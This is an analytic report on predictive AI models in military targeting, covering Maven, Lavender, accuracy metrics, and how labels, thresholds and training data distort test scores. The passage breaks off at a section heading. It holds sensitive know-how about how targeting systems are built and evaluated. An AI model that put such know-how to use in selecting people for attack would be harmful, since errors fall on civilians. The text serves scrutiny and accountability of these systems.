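# Design Choices, Test Data and Field Performance of Predictive Models in Military Targeting

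## What predictive models do in targeting and how their accuracy is measured

In military targeting, armed forces choose people or objects to attack, decide how to attack them, carry out the attack and assess the result. Over the past decade, they have increasingly used predictive models in this work. These are programs that learn from past examples to classify, score or rank new cases. A model may label a shape in a drone video as a truck, score a phone user's resemblance to known couriers, or rank possible targets.

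Before using a predictive targeting model, its developers and buyers run it on examples with known answers and count the mistakes. Those examples come from particular places, cameras and seasons, and usually from an earlier conflict or an exercise. To judge what a good test score means for a particular use in a particular conflict, one has to know what the model does, who decides how it behaves, and exactly what the score measures.

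### The targeting process and the software in it

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In the first phase, commanders set goals. In the second, staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. In the third, forces find and attack the target, and in the fourth, analysts assess the effect. In practice, the phases overlap, and the process returns to earlier ones.

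People who work on targeting use predictive models through decision support systems, which are software that gives analyses or recommendations to the person making the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides these systems into those that describe a situation, those that forecast, and those that recommend an action, and adds that many do more than one of these.

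Many decision support systems contain no learned model. The older kind follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gives the example of a learned model that identifies a missile by how closely the object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. Nobody wrote a rule for what a missile looks like, so people have to check the model by testing it.

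Outsiders often cannot tell whether an army's software uses AI. Writing about military AI regularly mentions GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that shares enemy locations with artillery units, but Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish that it uses AI, and some experts call it traditional software.

### Three tasks

A model that recognises objects takes in an image or a video frame and returns boxes around parts of it, each with a class such as "truck" and a score. Analysts use such models mostly in the second phase, when they search for possible targets, and in the third, when they track one. They can also use them in the fourth phase to help judge damage. After the model returns a box, an analyst opens the image, compares the box with other intelligence, and keeps or discards the box. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg that this kind of software had helped find targets for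 more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people had double-checked its recommendations.

An object that a model has correctly boxed in an image may still not be a target. The label "armoured fighting vehicle" is a description, while "85% confidence that this is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat" is a prediction. Both examples come from the ICRC, which holds that a person must decide whether anyone may lawfully attack the object.

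Models that score people use data on their behaviour, such as their calls, contacts and journeys. An early example is the US National Security Agency's Skynet program. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, it reportedly gathered metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network (records of calls and locations, without the conversations) and searched it for patterns in people's travel and contacts. It gave everyone a score, high for suspected couriers of terrorist organisations and low for civilians. Israel's Lavender, which journalists described in 2024, is a similar system. Such scores are used in the second phase, before a person's name is on any list. An analyst then looks for more information about a high scorer in other sources and decides whether to nominate that person as a target. Skynet was probably only one part of such a process. These scores are harder to check than results from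 imagery, because a photograph cannot show whether somebody is a courier.

The third task, which belongs to the second and third phases, is to rank or assess possible targets. Staff with more candidates than aircraft need to know which to put first. They also need estimates of how much a strike would achieve, how many civilians it might harm and which weapon would suit it. A targeting officer then works through the list, and a commander approves or refuses each attack. Blanchard and Bruun point out that prioritisation already influences which targets the user sees and concentrates on. A person may never review a candidate near the bottom. Ranking software can also use the results of the other two tasks as input. If the first model has misidentified a truck, the truck then appears on the list like any other entry.

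### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. It operates only in the third phase, whereas decision support systems can operate in several. Both kinds of system could use the same recognition model.

If a model mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle, an autonomous weapon will attack the car unless something prevents it. With a decision support system, according to Blanchard and Bruun, the mistake causes harm only if a person accepts the false output and acts on it. How much error is tolerable in such a system therefore depends partly on whether that person can catch it.

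Whether a person decides to engage can depend on a system's operating mode as well as its hardware. Operators can run the US Patriot air defence missile in a manual mode, in which a person decides to engage, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The US Defense Department set up Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017. Its first purpose was to use software to find objects in drone video, which analysts had until then watched by eye. Thousands of people labelled and sorted the data. By the end of 2017, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the software was supporting intelligence units in operations against the Islamic State. Google took part in the project until its employees protested in 2018. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more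 than 4 million hours of video.

Users now see the results on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. The government owns the system and the software company Palantir develops it (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). On the screen, yellow boxes may mark potential targets and blue ones no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists the jobs that AI tools do in the system, from recognising and tracking objects to matching weapons with targets and estimating collateral damage. The commentary also rejects the popular picture of an algorithm that turns raw data into a finished, approved target.

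The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022 (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A May 2024 contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official said at a conference that it had over 100,000 users by September 2026, twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official at the conference credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran.

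Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also report that 20 people at the corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. All these figures measure speed and volume, not how often the system is right. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, were added later. RUSI cites reporting that Anthropic's Claude was used in the Maven Smart System during the strikes on Iran. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) describes a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of xAI's Grok was used in the war. In October 2026, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's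 AI* (Stan, 2026). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly downloadable ones.

A trained classifier gives one answer per case from a fixed list of classes, so a tester can mark each answer right or wrong. A language model produces free text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a draft plan, and its output changes with the wording of the request. Testers can still count errors if they ask it closed questions, but it is unclear how to count a three-page summary that leaves out one important fact. For a similar reason, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* for distinguishing between kinds of military AI, since a criticism of one often does not apply to another.

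### From requirement to update

Suppose an army wants a model that finds military trucks in drone video. Schedules vary widely and armed forces seldom publish them, so the intervals here are rough. Project Maven took about eight months from founding to first use, which is fast.

1. A military sponsor, usually a programme office acting for the units that want the tool, writes the requirement: what to find, with which sensor, how reliably. This happens a year or more before use, sometimes several years. Blanchard and Bruun observe that people can fix general target types as early as the design stage, long before anybody has a particular truck in view.
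2. Developers collect data, together with the agencies that hold the archives. They mostly take what exists. For Maven that meant, at first, footage from the Middle East. Collection often begins a year or so ahead.
3. Annotators draw a box around each truck and record a label. They follow instructions from the developer or from experienced analysts, and the work takes weeks or months.
4. Engineers set some labelled examples aside as test data and train the model on the rest. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. One run takes hours to weeks. The engineers make many runs and keep one version, typically some months before use.
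5. Somebody sets the decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. As a rule the developer proposes it and the sponsor accepts it, at about the same time as the final training run. Some systems let users move it later.
6. Testers run the finished model on the test data, first at the developer and then, if the programme provides for it, in government. Officials decide whether the result is good enough. This is weeks or months before use.
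7. The platform's contractor connects the model to live feeds and designs what the user sees, in the last weeks or months. The model may come from a different company: RUSI describes outside models running inside Palantir's platform, which itself runs on Amazon's cloud. Whether an analyst sees a score of 0.55 or only a yellow box is a decision that somebody makes here.
8. In use, a commander decides to rely on the system for an operation, and an analyst decides about each box, with minutes or seconds to do it.
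9. Developers retrain the model on new data and issue an update, after days in some programmes and after many months in others. The update is a new model. The old test score belongs to the old one.

The analyst in the eighth step works with the results of the first seven and can change almost none of them.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Test data are examples that developers keep out of training and use to evaluate the finished model. Developers separate the two sets because a model can do very well on its training data by effectively memorising them, and then fail on new examples.

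In a hypothetical test set of 100 vehicles, 20 are labeled as targets. The model gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a decision threshold, such as 0.5.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not a target | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

In an example with 100 cases, 20 are true targets, and the model flags 16 of them along with 8 of the 80 non-targets. The base rate, the share of cases that are true targets, is 20%. Recall, the share of true targets that the model flags, is 80% (16 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it flags, is 10% (8 of 80). Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true targets, is about 67% (16 of 24).

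People often confuse the last two measures. In this table one flag in three is wrong, although a false positive rate of 10% may suggest one in ten. The one-in-three figure matters more to an analyst looking at a flagged vehicle. The share of correct answers, 88%, looks the best but is the least informative, since a model that never flagged anything would get 80%.

Changing the threshold changes all of these except the base rate. If the engineers raise it to 0.8, the same model might flag only 13 vehicles, 12 of them targets. Precision would rise to 92% and recall would fall to 60%. A recall figure is therefore an incomplete measure of accuracy without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

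A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match actual frequencies, so that nine in ten of the vehicles it scores at 90% are targets. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell targets from non-targets. If every score and the threshold were halved, the model would flag the same vehicles, but nine in ten of those it scored at 45% would be targets. An analyst can read "85% confidence" on a screen as an 85% chance that a vehicle is a tank only if somebody has checked the model's calibration on similar cases.

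Precision has a further peculiarity: it depends on the base rate, which is a fact about the place and not about the model. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

On a road with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets, the same model at the original threshold still flags 16 of the targets, but it also flags 98 of the other 980 vehicles, or 10%. Precision falls from 67% to 14%, and about six out of seven flagged vehicles are not targets. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model still flags 80% of targets and only 10% of other vehicles on the new road. The test supports that assumption only to the extent that its 100 vehicles and the camera that filmed them resemble those on the new road.

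## Deciding what the model predicts and what counts as a correct label

In the table of 100 vehicles, the model's answer counted as right if it matched the recorded answer, called a label. Before anyone can write labels, the military sponsor and the developers have to decide what the model should predict. This is the first design choice, and later work rarely corrects a bad one, because engineers collect data that fit the chosen definition, train the model to reproduce it and then test whether it does. A model trained to predict association with an armed group will pass its test if it finds associates, but it still predicts only association when a commander uses it to choose whom to attack.

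### From a legal status to a recorded answer

The Israeli military (IDF) summarised the legal rule in a 2024 statement to the Guardian: a person is a lawful target if they are a member of an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. Whether someone meets that rule can depend on facts that change within minutes. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the ICRC, gives the example of a system that correctly detects an enemy soldier whom it would be illegal to kill because he is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), for instance through being wounded or having surrendered.

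No sensor records legal status, so developers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. They usually make several such substitutions, each built on the last.

| | Person | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| What the commander needs to know | May we lawfully attack this man now? | May we lawfully attack this truck now? |
| Category chosen in its place | Member of an armed group | Military truck |
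| Label in the data | His name is on an intelligence list | An annotator typed "military truck" |
| What the model takes in | Calls, contacts, journeys | Pixels |

Each step down the table can introduce an error. The member may have surrendered. The list may include a man who left the group years ago or never joined. His calls may have an innocent explanation. A test compares the model's output with the label, so it can show whether the model correctly identified a "military truck" in an image, but not whether the law permits an attack on that truck.

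### Assumptions that turn data into information

Holland Michel argues that data mean nothing without assumptions. The number of calls between two phones is a measurement. An analyst who reads it as a tie within an organisation assumes that so many calls indicate such a tie and that each phone has only one user. Intent is harder because nobody can measure it, so analysts have to infer it from behaviour. A system may be more likely to mark a vehicle as hostile if its driving departs from a pattern somebody defined as normal, it comes from a certain area, and it appears shortly after a nearby attack. A family fleeing the attack could meet all three conditions.

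Carrying a weapon does not by itself make someone a lawful target, even in an area of active fighting. Police officers and hunters carry weapons too, and other objects can be mistaken for weapons. Holland Michel cites a December 2008 airstrike on civilians in Gaza, which decision makers approved after mistaking oxygen tanks for rockets. He also notes that a war correspondent may visit the same places and speak to the same people as a fighter. Skynet gave one well-known journalist a high score.

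Software that ranks targets has a similar difficulty. It needs a number for the military significance of each target, and planners have to assign that number because they cannot look it up.

Holland Michel accepts that analysts who work without software also rely on assumptions, but he is concerned that automation hides more of them from the user. A reviewer can read a hand-written rule and object to it, but a learned model may have millions of parameters, and Holland Michel likens each one to an assumption about what the data mean. Labels are easier to inspect than parameters because people write the labelling instructions, and anyone with access to those instructions can find out who counted as a member.

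### Lavender: who counted as a member

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the news site Local Call, gives the most detailed public account of such a definition. It covers Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, and relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023 and had used AI to generate targets.

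According to these officers, the army first widened its definition of a "human target". In earlier wars the term meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians nearby, and officers assembled evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army extended it to every operative of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, too many to investigate by hand. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that the army did not know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. It therefore probably had few confirmed examples of the people it wanted the model to find.

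Lavender reportedly rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based on characteristics they share with known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists such characteristics for a similar "target machine", including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone and address. The Jerusalem Post, citing three people who spoke to The Washington Post, gives the same factors for Lavender and adds being named in Hamas files.

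Some of these are much stronger evidence than others. A name in a group's own files is some evidence of membership, if not of the person's role. Frequent moves are much weaker evidence in a war zone. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory may move repeatedly or borrow a relative's phone to survive.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender was probably trained using positive-unlabelled learning. It based this on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science, which it believes described either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Ordinary training uses labelled examples of both classes, here members and non-members. In positive-unlabelled learning, developers have a list of presumed members and a large population they have not labelled. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the people on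 the list, then gives high scores to others who resemble them.

Engineers use this method in many fields where confirmed negatives are hard to get. Its simplest form assumes that the listed cases are a random sample of all true cases. An intelligence list is unlikely to be a random sample, because it consists of people the service had some reason to notice. If the data include no confirmed civilians, developers testing the model also cannot count false positives without investigating people one by one, because a civilian with a high score looks the same as an undiscovered member.

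Human Rights Watch concludes that the method is not adequate for identifying lawful military targets. That seems right if the score is the only evidence, but it would be too harsh if the method is used to find leads for an analyst to investigate. Whether the criticism applies therefore depends largely on whether an analyst did investigate.

The labels are also in dispute. A source who had worked with the military team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. This account comes from one person, but it is consistent with those of the system's users, who said it sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of operatives. They said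 it also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

If a few civil defence workers are wrongly labelled as members and their calls are used to train the model, it will raise the score of anyone else in Gaza with a similar pattern of calls. The source made this point and added that it held even for somebody who thought the ministry's employees deserved to die.

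### The threshold, the sample check and the review

Officers could change the score at which a person became a target, and B. said they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. The number of marked people peaked at 37,000, the figure many accounts of Lavender repeat, and it rose and fell with what B. called the bar for being a Hamas operative. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the system also marked civil defence personnel and police officers. In B.'s account, the threshold and the definition had become hard to tell apart, so an officer who wanted more targets could in effect change who counted as a member.

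About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found the system 90% accurate, and the army then approved its lists for general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen a person.

For alleged junior operatives, the only remaining check was that the target was a man, often made by listening to his voice. B. said that it took him about 20 seconds. The reasoning was that the military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check can detect only women wrongly labelled as operatives. It would miss a male civil defence worker with the same wrong label, and also the son or brother to whom an operative had given his phone, which according to B. was the most common mistake. In the case of the phone, the data linked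 to it may well describe an operative, but a different man now carries it.

The officers disagree about how long this went on. One, called E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said that some weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the list of people to be tracked to their homes grew to include everyone Lavender had marked.

### The Israeli military's account

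The IDF rejects this description. In a statement the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a misunderstanding of its directives and the law. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. In a longer explanation that June, the IDF (2024) described its tools as big data processing of a kind that militaries use worldwide. It later told The Washington Post, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that the tools had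 "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

Part of this disagreement arises because the IDF cites its directives, while the officers describe what they did under pressure over a few weeks, so both accounts could be true.

It is harder to accept the denial that any tool tries to predict who is a terrorist. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of the 2023 lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer described a machine that detects dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, but he stressed that people make the final decisions. He did not call the machine Lavender, so the lecture does not prove the denial false. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

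Even if Lavender is only a database, someone has to decide which people to record in it as military operatives. Analysts who consult it rely on that person's definition of an operative.

### What "correct" meant in the 90% check

The staff checked a sample of people whom the system had already selected. Their 90% figure therefore estimates precision and doesn't show how many members the system missed. Sampling error was probably small, since a random sample of 400 measures a share of 90% to within about three percentage points.

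It is even less clear what a checker had to find before marking a name as correct. +972 Magazine reports in one passage that the system was 90% accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different findings because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its ministries, so a person could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

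Suppose the checkers examined 400 people and found that 360 of them, or 90%, were affiliated with Hamas. If 60 of those 360 worked for a ministry or for civil defence and had no military role, then 300 of the 400, or 75%, were members of the military wing. The 60 is an invented number, and the real one may have been much smaller, but a report of "90% accuracy" would not show how many of the 360 had no military role.

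Membership of the military wing is closer to the legal rule than affiliation is, and the IDF treats it as sufficient to make a person a lawful target. An attack on a member can still be unlawful, for example if the member is wounded or surrendering, and a commander must separately judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used, since +972 Magazine says only that they checked "manually". If they used the same lists and phone records that had produced the scores, they could confirm that Lavender had processed its inputs properly, but they would have repeated any mistake in those inputs. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* notes that the error rate came from an internal assessment with no independent audit.

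Some writers nevertheless convert the error rate into a number of people. The Lieber Institute at West Point published an analysis inferring that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, which is an estimate of how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed. It assumes that the error rate in the sample also held when the list was longest, and that the checkers accepted only members of the military wing as correct. If the army lengthened the list by lowering the threshold, or if the checkers accepted any affiliation with Hamas, 3,700 is probably too low.

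### How wrong labels distort a test score

Labels are seldom perfect in any field, and their errors change what a test score means. Consider a test with two possible answers, "target" and "not a target". Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *q* the accuracy of the labels. Suppose for now that model errors and label errors are independent, so that a label is no more likely to be wrong where the model is wrong than where it is right. With *a* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.90, a test of 1,000 cases gives the following results.

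| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tester sees only whether model and label agree. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. Hence

measured agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

Here that is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, although the model is right 95% of the time. In 95 of the 1,000 cases, the tester counts an annotator's mistake as the model's. A perfect model would score 90%, because 10% of the labels are wrong.

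If the tester knows *q*, and the errors really are independent, the true accuracy follows from the measured agreement *m*:

a = (m + q − 1) / (2q − 1).

With *m* = 0.86 and *q* = 0.90 this gives back 0.95.

A model's errors are plausibly independent of the label errors when the label errors are slips, such as an annotator clicking on the wrong class. Slips follow no pattern, so a model trained on many examples cannot easily reproduce them. Independence is not plausible when the mistakes follow a rule. If annotators follow instructions to label civil defence workers as operatives, they all make the same mistake, and the model learns it from the training data. The test labels come from the same process, so the model scores higher if it repeats the mistake. If such labels are wrong in one case in ten and the model reproduces them exactly, it scores 100% on the test despite being wrong in one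 case in ten.

A programme office that chooses between the two models by test score will buy the worse one. The model that has learned the labellers' mistakes scores 100%, although it is right 90% of the time. The model with independent errors is right 95% of the time and scores 86%.

Without assuming that the model's errors are independent of the label errors, a tester can give only a range for the model's true accuracy. If the model agrees with the labels in 86% of cases and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy lies between 76% and 96%. It is 96% if all the wrong labels are in cases where the model and the label disagree, and 76% if none are.

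High overall label accuracy can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people are members of an armed group, and annotators label all 200 correctly but wrongly mark 1% of the other 9,800 as members. Their labels are 99% accurate. But the model learns what a member looks like from the 298 people labeled as members, and 98 of them, about a third, are not members.

### Objects and people

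Developers of a model that finds trucks can often check whether a label is true by finding a sharper image of the same place or one taken from another angle. They can also film their own trucks on a training ground, where they know the correct labels in advance. Annotators can still mistake a decoy or a burnt-out hulk for a working truck, but someone could in principle inspect the object in person.

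The more a label describes, the harder it is to establish whether it is correct. Holland Michel's list of meanings that one might attach to an object includes its type (such as car or truck), its identity (such as military truck or medical truck) and its purpose (such as a resupply mission). A good image may be enough to determine the type, but identity may depend on markings that the camera cannot resolve, and purpose may depend on the driver's orders. A developer who reports one accuracy figure for "vehicle recognition" may be combining labels of very different quality.

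Armed groups conceal their membership, so the evidence for labeling someone a member is usually indirect. It may be a captured document, an informant's report or a confession, and each can be wrong or out of date. A man who joined in 2019 and left in 2021 will still be labeled a member in 2023 unless somebody corrects the record. Confirming that a person does not belong is even harder, and an intelligence service has little reason to spend time on it.

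Annotators also need a decision about who counts as an operative, which more data cannot provide. A source critical of Lavender asked +972 Magazine whether a person who takes no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether a former member is one. Even an analyst who knew everything about such a person would need that decision to choose a label.

### Ways to improve labels

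A common way to reduce labeling errors is to have several annotators label each case without seeing one another's answers. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. This works well for slips and blurred images. But if all three follow the same bad instruction or read the same faulty intelligence file, the majority is no better than one of them alone. High agreement shows that the annotators are consistent, not that they are correct, and it can overstate even their consistency when targets are rare. Two annotators who each mark a random 2% of cases as members will agree on about 96% of cases.

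In independent adjudication, a more experienced analyst who does not know the model's score reviews cases using evidence that the annotators did not have. An adjudicator who sees only disputed cases will miss those where all the annotators made the same error, so the review should also include a random sample of undisputed cases. That sample gives an estimate of *q*, which is needed to correct the test score. Adjudication is slow and expensive, and it requires additional evidence, which is not always available. There may be a second photograph of a truck, but for a suspected courier the adjudicator may have only the phone records that the annotators already used.

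Developers can also let annotators answer "unknown". This keeps weak guesses out of the training data, but it makes the test easier if the developers then leave the unknown cases out of it. If annotators mark 300 of 1,000 cases as unknown and the model gets 95% of the other 700 right, its accuracy on the full 1,000 could be anything from 66.5% to 96.5%. In use, the model will face the hard cases too. When the cases are people, Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, so users may not treat those marked unknown as possible targets when they run short of other targets.

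When the definition of a category is in doubt, it helps to record what is known about a person instead of a verdict on whether they belong to it. An annotator would write "fighter", "police officer", "ministry employee" or "civil defence worker" instead of "operative", with a date and the kind of evidence. Developers could then report how often the model flags each group, and a military lawyer could see which groups the word "member" covered. This would not make an informant's report more reliable, and the sponsor would still have to decide which groups the model should look for.

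## Choosing the data, the model and the decision threshold

After the sponsor decides what the model should predict, developers choose the examples, the classes, the inputs, the training method, the version they keep and the decision threshold. Each choice changes which vehicles or people the model flags. Some choices barely change the test score, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice their effect.

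### Places, sensors and periods

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) argues that a system works as intended only if the data it collects in the field match the data its developers used to build and test it. Much of that match depends on where, when and with which camera the developers choose to collect examples.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one such decision, whether to train a detector further on public drone images. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, tested eight families of freely available object detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that no outside developer could have used for training. They tested each detector as downloaded and again after further training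 on VisDrone, a public set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. The scores below are average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 100. A detector's box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

| Detector | Filmed from the air | Filmed from the ground | All frames |
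|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (R50), as downloaded | 17.5 | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| RT-DETR (R50), after drone images | 27.1 | 18.9 | 26.7 |
| YOLO11 (X), as downloaded | 13.3 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| YOLO11 (X), after drone images | 18.8 | 10.6 | 16.9 |

Extra training on drone images improved both detectors on air footage and made both worse on ground footage. For RT-DETR the two changes almost cancel out, so the overall score in the last column hides the effect of the extra training. About 80% of the test frames came from the ground. If about 80% had come from the air instead, the detectors with extra training would probably have had the better overall scores.

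The team could not separate the effect of viewpoint from the effect of location, because all the air footage came from a military site in France and all the ground footage came from a snowy test area in Norway. They acknowledge this weakness and would have preferred footage from both viewpoints at both sites. Armed forces that rely on existing archives often have the same problem, since each drone usually flies over the same region.

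### Objects without a class

A model can label objects only with the classes it was trained on. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on attacks that tamper with training data, describes a dataset of 1,456 images with three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Because there is no class for civilian trucks, a detector trained on these images can mark a farmer's truck as a military truck or a car, or leave it unmarked. This gap did no harm in research on tampering, but the same classes would be dangerous in a targeting tool.

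A missing class can also inflate the scores of the remaining ones. Many classifiers calculate a raw score *z* for each class and convert the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of class k = e^(z_k) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j).

If the farmer's truck gets raw scores of 1 for car, 2 for military truck and 0 for tank, the shares are 24%, 67% and 9%. The 67% reflects only how well "military truck" scored against the other two classes. Adding a class for civilian trucks, with a raw score of 3, lowers the share for "military truck" to 24% and gives "civilian truck" 64%. (In practice, retraining with the new class would change the other raw scores too.) Some detectors score each class separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 100%, but without a civilian truck class they still have no correct label for the farmer's truck.

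Developers tend to start the list of classes from what the user wants to find. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses a public drone dataset with seven "military-relevant" classes, including artillery, missile, radar and multiple rocket launcher. It would be safer to start from things that look like a target, such as a tractor with a trailer, an ambulance or a police officer with a rifle. But an extra class helps only if the sensor can pick up the difference. A drone camera's resolution may be too low to distinguish a police uniform from a soldier's, in which case developers can only offer the class "armed person" and leave the distinction to other evidence.

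Rare classes also have little influence on the overall score. If a test set has 5,000 trucks and 12 ambulances, a model that misclassifies every ambulance loses about a quarter of a percentage point.

Developers sometimes merge classes for convenience, but Liezenga and colleagues had to because their civilian training images contained no tanks. They put T-72 tanks and civilian cars into a single class, "vehicle", along with the ambulances and fire engines that some of the downloaded detectors could recognise. They point out that a person would then have to judge whether a detected vehicle is a threat, and that they did not intend these models for operations. Merging ten classes into one takes a minute, but to split one class into ten, annotators have to look at every image again. At ten seconds a box, 50,000 boxes would take them about 139 hours.

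### Features and image size

Features are the inputs from which a model calculates its answer. For a model that scores people, developers choose them one by one. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) note in *One Model Many Scores* that removing a protected attribute such as race does not necessarily make a model fairer, because other features correlate with it. Similarly, if a developer removes a person's home district but keeps the records of which phone masts handled his calls, those records still indicate the district.

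For image models, developers choose the camera, the wavelength and the image size. If engineers shrink a drone frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide to make the model faster, a truck 48 pixels long becomes 16 pixels long. Liezenga and colleagues ran all their detectors on images of 640 by 640 pixels and found that none did well on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels filmed from the air. Every detector scored below 10 out of 100 on a stricter version of average precision. They did not test how much a larger image would have helped.

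### Synthetic images and the training objective

Because real military images are scarce, developers also make artificial ones. They render 3D models of vehicles in a simulated landscape or generate images with a diffusion model. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports that the second method improved object detection. Liezenga and colleagues recommend supplementing real images with synthetic ones, but still urge armed forces to invest in varied real datasets.

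Synthetic images can show a tank at angles and in weather that nobody has filmed. But they contain only the variation that the generator can produce, so they will not include tanks covered with branches or improvised armour if the generator never adds these.

Generated examples also change the base rate in the training data. Suppose engineers generate so many tanks that half the training examples are tanks, while only 2% of vehicles on the road are. A model that is well calibrated on the training mix will give scores that are far too high on the road. If tanks look the same in the training data as on the road, and so do other vehicles, the engineers can correct a score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The training odds are 1 to 1 and the real odds are 2 to 98, so the corrected odds are 9 × 2/98,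 or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%.

The training objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise, usually a measure of how far the outputs are from the labels. In its standard form, it gives a missed tank and a false alarm equal weight. Engineers can weight false alarms more heavily, for example nine times as much. For a vehicle whose true probability *p* of being a tank is 50%, the model will then tend towards a score of

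p / (p + 9(1 − p)) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1.

The model has become more cautious, but its scores no longer match probabilities. Whoever sets the threshold later needs to know that.

### Many models with the same score

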